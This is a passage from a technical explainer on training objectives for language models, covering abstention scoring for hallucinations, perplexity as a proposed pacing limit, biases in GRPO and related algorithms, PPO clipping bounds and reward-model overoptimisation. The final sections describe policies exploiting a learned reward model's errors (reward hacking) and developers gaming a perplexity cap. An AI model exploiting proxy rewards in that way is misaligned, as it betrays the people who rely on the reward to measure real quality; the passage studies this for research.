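The theorem explains a model's errors better than its confidence. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, which correctly reflects its ignorance. It still words its answer confidently because people rarely hedge when they state a birthday. The theorem also applies less well after fine-tuning, because repeated passes over a small dataset can make a model overconfident and move δ away from zero.

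Errors are also not inevitable for a finished product, since a system that always replied "I don't know" would make none. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of confident errors partly to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, so that even a 1-in-365 guess raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 60 percent sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering. Wei Xing (2025) objected in *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow* that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. This is an objection to the remedy as a business decision and does not refute the statistical argument.

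### Perplexity as a yardstick of capability

Perplexity became a policy question in late 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use it as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

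Models may reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes this proposal and points out a difficulty. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 nats on the same 1,000 characters of text, but one divides the text into 200 tokens and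 the other into 250. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both, which solves this part of the problem.

The harder problem is that perplexity leaves out what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning on correct answers can greatly improve a model without making it a better predictor of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company's reply to the proposal. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: the measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it through choices about training and test format, and a cap would push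 them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. That summary also gives these figures from the reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable guide to pretraining but a poor guide to finished models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite almost three years of progress.

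A cap would also give developers a reason to manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, for the same reason as in the coin example. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Developers could also keep improving their training methods under the cap, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, preferably combined with limits on algorithmic progress, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time.

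Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed base-model perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if post-training and extra computation at the time of use were the only ways left to improve a model under a cap.

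## Reinforcement learning objectives that re-weight success: GRPO

Much of the capability that perplexity doesn't measure comes from reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. For each prompt, the model samples several answers, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that a sampled answer to a given prompt is right. The true objective is the average of p over all prompts, which is 1 minus the expected error rate if the checker makes no mistakes. The widely used algorithm GRPO instead maximises the average of a nonlinear function of p, so the same increase in p counts for more on some prompts than on others.

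### The policy gradient

The model's weights determine π(y), the probability of each answer y. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all right answers. There are too many of these to list, so training has to estimate the slope of p from samples. The slope of ln π(y) is the slope of π(y) divided by π(y), and therefore

∇p = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = E[R(y)∇ln π(y)].

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, R(y) is the reward, and the average is over answers sampled from the model. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses sampled answers to estimate the policy gradient, which is the gradient of the average reward, and moves the weights in that direction. With rewards of 0 and 1, each step amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, so a model that never answers correctly has nothing to learn from.

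The estimate is noisy, but subtracting a baseline b from the reward can reduce the noise. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so the average of ∇ln π(y) is zero, and using R − b in place of R leaves the average update unchanged. R − b estimates the answer's advantage over the model's average.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and gives a right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is currently 0.5. Then ∇ln π is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, a right answer gives an update of 0.5 and a wrong one gives 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, every answer gives an update of 0.25, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears, though a baseline rarely removes all of the noise.

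Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), notes that this roughly doubles memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, avoids the critic by comparing answers to the same prompt. To compute an answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

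Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, but subtracting the group mean does not. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using the average reward of the other answers as the baseline, which is unbiased.

### The objective behind each choice of advantage

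In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) work out what such algorithms maximise. Suppose the model samples M answers to a prompt. Each right answer gets weight bₛ and each wrong answer gets weight aₛ, where s is the number of right answers among the other M − 1.

For a fixed s, subtracting aₛ from both weights leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does. A right answer then has weight bₛ − aₛ and a wrong one has weight zero, so the average update is (bₛ − aₛ)∇p. Averaging over s, which follows a binomial distribution, gives h′(p)∇p, where

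h′(p) = E[bₛ − aₛ].

This is the slope of some function h(p), so the algorithm maximises the average of h(p) over prompts. If right answers always have more weight than wrong ones, h is increasing.

REINFORCE uses weights of 1 and 0, so h′(p) = 1 and h(p) = p, the true objective. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the average of the right answers in each group and skips groups that have none. Its weights are M/(s + 1) and 0, which give

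h′(p) = [1 − (1 − p)ᴹ]/p.

When p is well above 1/M, this is close to 1/p, the derivative of ln p. If we sample until a fixed number of correct answers appears, the objective is exactly ln p.

In a very large group, GRPO divides the policy gradient by the true standard deviation of the rewards, √[p(1 − p)]. The resulting slope is 1/√[p(1 − p)], which gives

h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) reached the same result in the same month. It also shows how to work in reverse, from an objective to an update. To maximise any smooth function F of the success rate, it multiplies each centred reward by F′(p̂), where p̂ is the share of right answers in the group.

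The table compares a possible improvement on a hard prompt with one on a prompt of medium difficulty. The rows for finite groups use Davis and Recht's formula. Each function has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Objective | Gain from raising p from 0.01 to 0.03 | Gain from raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (p) | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Rejection sampling in the limit (ln p) | 1.099 | 0.095 |
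| GRPO in the limit (2 arcsin √p) | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| GRPO with 64 answers per prompt | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| GRPO with 8 answers per prompt | 0.051 | 0.093 |

The second improvement raises the average success rate two and a half times as much as the first, but large-group GRPO favours the first. It also gives extra weight to very easy prompts, since raising p from 0.97 to 0.99 is again worth 0.148, whereas rejection sampling gives extra weight only to hard prompts.

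With eight answers per prompt, GRPO ranks the two improvements in the same order as the true objective. At p = 0.01, all eight answers are wrong 92 percent of the time, and the group then produces no update. The slope of h stays between about 1.9 and 2.6 at this group size but has no upper bound in the large-group limit. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which brings the objective closer to p.

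### When the objectives share an optimum

Davis and Recht argue that the choice of h may matter little. All these functions are increasing, so a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly maximises all of them at once. They compare choosing h to choosing between hinge and logistic loss, which give similar classifiers when data are plentiful. In both cases, the argument can fail when the model class is restricted.

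Suppose a model cannot distinguish three kinds of prompt, which have different right answers and make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of prompts. It must therefore use the same answer probabilities for all three. The table shows the probabilities that maximise each objective.

| Objective | Probabilities of the three answers | Success in one attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1, 0, 0 | 40% | 40% |
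| 2 arcsin √p | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 38% | 65% |
| ln p | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 34% | 87% |

The objective bias is 2 percentage points with the arcsine and 6 with the logarithm for a user who asks once, but the re-weighting helps a user who can check five attempts and keep a correct one. With groups of eight, GRPO would always choose the first answer, and its bias in this example would be zero.

The choice of h can also matter for a flexible model if training stops before every prompt is solved. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a separate weight, so training on one prompt did not affect the others. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 without the division by the standard deviation. That standard deviation is never above one half, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. Part of GRPO's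 higher success rate could therefore come from larger updates on all prompts rather than from extra weight on hard ones.

### Difficulty weighting and equal variance

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation, which restores p as the objective.

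Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the update from a single group. Let σ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and let D be the average of ∇ln π(y) over the right answers minus its average over the wrong ones. GRPO's update is σD, and Dr. GRPO's is σ²D. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if only one is. For the same D, the update from the lopsided group is 66 percent as large as that from the even group under GRPO, and 44 percent as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's update is still largest for evenly split groups, but it shrinks less for lopsided ones than it would under the true objective.

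Bay and Yearick describe this weighting as a necessary consequence of equalising variance. With 16 answers, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of 0.125 if p is 0.5, but only 0.054 if p is 0.05. Statisticians have long used the arcsine to put such proportions on a scale where the standard deviation is about the same for all p, in this case about 0.25. This scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, and the stretching factor is the weight 1/√[p(1 − p)], which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

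This explains where the weights come from, but it does not show that equal variance is worth its drawbacks. Thrampoulidis and colleagues do not settle how the transform relates to training stability, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to p itself. Bay and Yearick say the weighting may help with hard prompts, but do not settle whether it improves performance on problems easier or harder than those used in training.

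To estimate the size of the effect, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 13.9 percent of the total update without division by the standard deviation and 24.7 percent with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the division raised this share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

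Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect are a larger practical problem, because they produce no update. A group of G answers has this outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On Big-Math, this would happen to 44 percent of groups of eight. Another 2025 method, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), discards these groups and samples others to fill the batch. If the replacements come from randomly chosen prompts, the relative weights of the prompts do not change, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to the update. Redrawing answers for the same prompt until the group contains both correct and incorrect ones would give extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

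### Length bias

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, which introduces a second bias. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the exact policy gradient adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by their number. Dividing makes each token's weight depend on the length of the answer. The weights for the group with two right answers out of eight are as follows.

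| | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.0173 | 0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

Training therefore favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports this bias and finds that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating human-written solutions, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have caused part of this growth. They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length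 and the division is harmless.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics and testing it on five benchmarks. Answers became longer under both methods as rewards rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so these comparisons do not separate the length bias from the difficulty bias.

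Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs. It solved 43.3 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, then a record for a model of its size. The unbiased objective can therefore work well, though removing the bias may not be what produced the record.

Correcting the length bias may leave other conclusions unchanged. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same performance trends when the experiment was repeated with Liu and colleagues' correction.

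### Alternatives with biases of their own

DAPO and Dr. GRPO give every token in a group equal weight, apart from the sign and size of its advantage. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that this makes the influence of right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If four right answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500 each, the wrong answers have three times the total weight.

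In Dr. GRPO, the extra tokens in long answers do not bias the expected update, because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero over answers sampled from π, whatever their lengths. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which varies, so groups with long answers get less weight.

Huang and colleagues cite as evidence of harm that the loss drifted well above zero when every token had equal weight. But before each update, this loss is the length-weighted average of the advantages with its sign reversed, so it is positive whenever the wrong answers are longer. A positive loss is therefore not evidence that the gradient is wrong. The imbalance could still do harm by making updates noisier.

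Their remedy averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in its set. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model and training problems | Average within each answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
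| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule was best in three of the four settings, but it led by more than 0.3 points in only one. It was best in two settings when judged by each run's peak accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that averaging over all tokens works better when answer lengths vary widely, and averaging within each answer works better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. Their two models fit this pattern.

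Length bias can also make answers shorter, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They consider the bias minor in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that ignores an entire answer once its probability has changed too much. In practice, this removes more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining updates come mostly from right answers, where the bias favours brevity. In one experiment with a model that reads images, answers became steadily shorter. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training set prevented the shortening.

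Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's loss by its length. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 37.3 to 41.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 59.2 to 76.3 percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The corrected models also wrote answers 51 and 63 percent longer, respectively, so these results do not show which method is more accurate at the same answer length.

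### Reusing old answers and the trust region bound

The functions of p derived above apply to training that uses each batch of answers for one update. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the answers come from an outdated policy. Importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, would correct this exactly on average, but the ratio for a whole answer can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 percent more likely, the answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

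PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio for each token. The resulting objective is an older surrogate that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes as a local approximation to the expected return. It accounts for the new policy's choice of each token but assumes that the preceding text still comes from the old policy.

Suppose an answer is right only if both of its tokens are right, and the old policy gets each one right with probability 0.5. If the new policy raises both probabilities to 0.5 + d, the true success rate is

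(0.5 + d)² = 0.25 + d + d²,

while the surrogate is 0.25 + d. The two have the same slope at d = 0. At d = 0.1 they are 0.36 and 0.35, but at d = 0.4 they are 0.81 and 0.65. The surrogate can also be too high. If an answer is right only when its two tokens differ, and the new policy chooses the same token 90 percent of the time in both positions, the surrogate stays at 0.5 while true success falls to 0.18.

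In general, the error is at most proportional to the square of the change in policy. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions. (This distance is the most by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any set of tokens.) After t tokens, the distributions over preceding text differ by at most tα. At any point in the text, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αA, where A is the largest possible advantage. For answers of T tokens, combining these limits bounds the surrogate's error by

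2A·T(T − 1)·α².

In the first example, with d = 0.1 and A = 0.5, the bound is 0.02 and the true error is 0.01. With 1,000 tokens, A = 1, and α = 0.001, the bound is about 2, which is useless because two success rates can differ by at most 1.

By Pinsker's inequality, α² is at most half the largest KL divergence. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the resulting guarantee for training with a checker in the form

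true return ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence),

where C is a constant. At the old policy, the divergence is zero and the two sides are equal. A new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the true return as well.

The practical version of trust region policy optimisation gives up part of this guarantee. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a chosen limit. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved a bound that uses an average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that a step can still lower the return, but only by a bounded amount that depends on the limit.

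PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), replaces the KL limit with clipping, which is cheaper to compute. If r is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and A is now its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min[rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A],

where clip returns the nearest value to r in the given range. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the objective rises until r reaches 1.2 and is flat beyond that. With A = −1, reducing r below 0.8 brings no further gain. If an update moves r the wrong way, for instance to 1.5 when A is −1, the minimum keeps the unclipped value, so the slope still pushes r back down.

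Clipping keeps only part of the trust region guarantee. The clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, but the surrogate may itself exceed the true return. Clipping also does not confine the policy to a region, because all tokens share the model's weights. An update driven by some tokens can push the ratios of others far past the limit, where the objective is flat and provides no gradient to bring them back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a step can go arbitrarily far this way, though the clipped objective still has an improvement guarantee under a theory called mirror learning.

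A limit on ratios also allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute change in probability than common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, which hardly affects the distance between the policies. Shen and colleagues warn that this restriction can suppress exploration. DAPO loosens it by raising the upper limit on the ratio, typically to 1.28, while keeping the lower limit at 0.8.

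## Optimising a learned reward model

A computer can check the answer to a sum, but not the quality of a story or a piece of advice. For tasks like these, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each response a score. They use this score in place of an automatic check. Maximising the score improves the responses at first, but past some point the score usually keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

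### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe it, starts with a model fine-tuned on good answers. This initial policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

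1/(1 + e^−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]).

A reward difference of 1 then means 73 percent of choices favour the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. Training minimises the average of −ln(p), where p is the modelled probability of the choice people made. This is the logistic loss again, with the difference in reward as the margin.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which stay the same if a constant is added to every reward for a prompt. If people chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons covering every possible response would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and maximising it would introduce no objective bias. Real comparisons are limited in number and mostly cover the kind of response that the initial policy writes, so the reward model has to extrapolate to other responses.

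Developers maximise the score in two main ways. One is best-of-n sampling from the initial policy, with the reward model's score deciding which response to return. It moves the distribution of responses by a KL divergence that depends only on n. Let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this density, and the average of ln u is −1/n, so

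KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The other way is reinforcement learning, usually with a policy gradient method such as PPO. It changes the policy's weights to maximise the average score minus β × KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the initial policy and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the new policy π close to it. As with GDSD, the exact solution re-weights each response's initial probability, here by exp(r/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this formula into the pairwise loss and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

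### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

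Gold scores rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting the initial gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd);
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The slope of the first curve is a − 2bd, so best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). With illustrative constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 nats, or n of about 147.

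| Responses sampled (n) | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

In this example, ten samples bring most of the attainable gain, and the fall after the peak is slow.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve accurately predicted the gold scores when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small d.

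Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

Gold scores improved with larger proxies and with more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same ones did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

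At any given KL, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but no measurable advantage in gold score. The penalty only kept the policy from moving further from its starting point, as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Collecting new comparisons along the way should help more. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, with a and b unchanged. The reinforcement learning curve then gives a total of

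k × (d/k)[a − b ln(d/k)] = d(a − b ln d) + bd ln k.

The extra gain grows with ln k, so going from 10 stages to 20 adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each retraining helps less than the last.

Gao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two similar methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. As they loosened the KL constraint, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, most runs performed best before they had gone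 through a quarter of the training data.

### What random error can explain

The simplest account of a flawed proxy is that it equals the truth plus noise. Let the true reward X have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the proxy be U = X + Z, where the error Z is independent of X and normal with mean 0 and variance τ². The covariance of X and U is σ², and the variance of U is σ² + τ². Therefore X − kU is uncorrelated with U if

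k = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

Uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent, so X − kU averages zero at every value of U. A response with proxy score u therefore has expected true reward ku.

If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5, and the true reward is on average half the proxy reward. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-10 raises the proxy by 2.18 and the true reward by 1.09, while best-of-1,000 raises the proxy by 4.58 and the true reward by 2.29. This is the winner's curse from the first section, with k in place of h². The shortfall grows, but the true reward keeps rising, so normally distributed noise cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

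Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose the training answers are 50 to 300 words long and the longer ones are better. The reward model may learn that length is good in general. Optimisation then produces 2,000-word answers that score very highly but that people don't want to read.

Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are fairly common, could also cause a decline. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavy tail, then raising the minimum proxy score for selecting responses eventually returns their average true reward to its starting value. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors. If the error is light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward can keep growing.

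A KL penalty gives little protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that under the initial policy a response has an error above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses and average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time raises its average proxy score by about 20, with a KL divergence from the initial policy of only 0.08 nats. If the policy instead uses errors above a million, the same gain requires less than 0.0002 nats. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so this problem probably does not occur in current systems.

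If a reward model's errors are independent noise of any kind, better responses are still more likely to get high scores. A rule that gives more weight to higher-scoring responses therefore cannot lower the average true reward below its starting value. Yet such falls do occur. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model with no KL penalty, and the language model's average score under a larger reward model dropped from 16.37 to 9.16. The small model's errors must therefore have depended on the responses.

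### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with mean μ and variance σ². Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come, and the initial policy also chooses without regard to reward. A KL budget K limits how far the new policy may move from the initial one. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain Δ over the initial policy satisfies

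Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two short parts. The first uses the inequality that moved the PAC-Bayes proof from P to Q, with the initial policy as P and the new policy as Q. Let φ be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the initial policy R is normal, so the average of exp[t(R − μ)] is exp(t²σ²/2). This gives

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

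Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

For the second part, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM suit a given prompt on average. The data contain no information about the rewards of any other response, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. Let Z be the largest value of R − μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is positive. The gain is at most the average of Z. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp[t(R − μ)] over those responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality,

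tE[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2,

and the best t now gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

When K is not the limit, the ceiling grows very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If p is 0.01, the ceiling is 2.26σ with 600 comparisons, 4.17σ with 300,000 and 4.33σ with 600,000. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and M are large.

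Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

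However, ln M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two for that proxy. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. The experiment gives strong evidence that gains grow roughly logarithmically with data, and weaker evidence for the square root. It covers selecting and re-weighting sampled responses. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

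The paper recommends that the KL budget K grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget rises by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. The theorem does not fix the level of K, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can look up. It also does not predict that average true reward falls when the budget is too large, because the proxy in its construction is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons, and maximising that can never lower the average true reward. Too large a budget does harm only because real reward models are worse than this ideal proxy.

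### Guarantees from correlation

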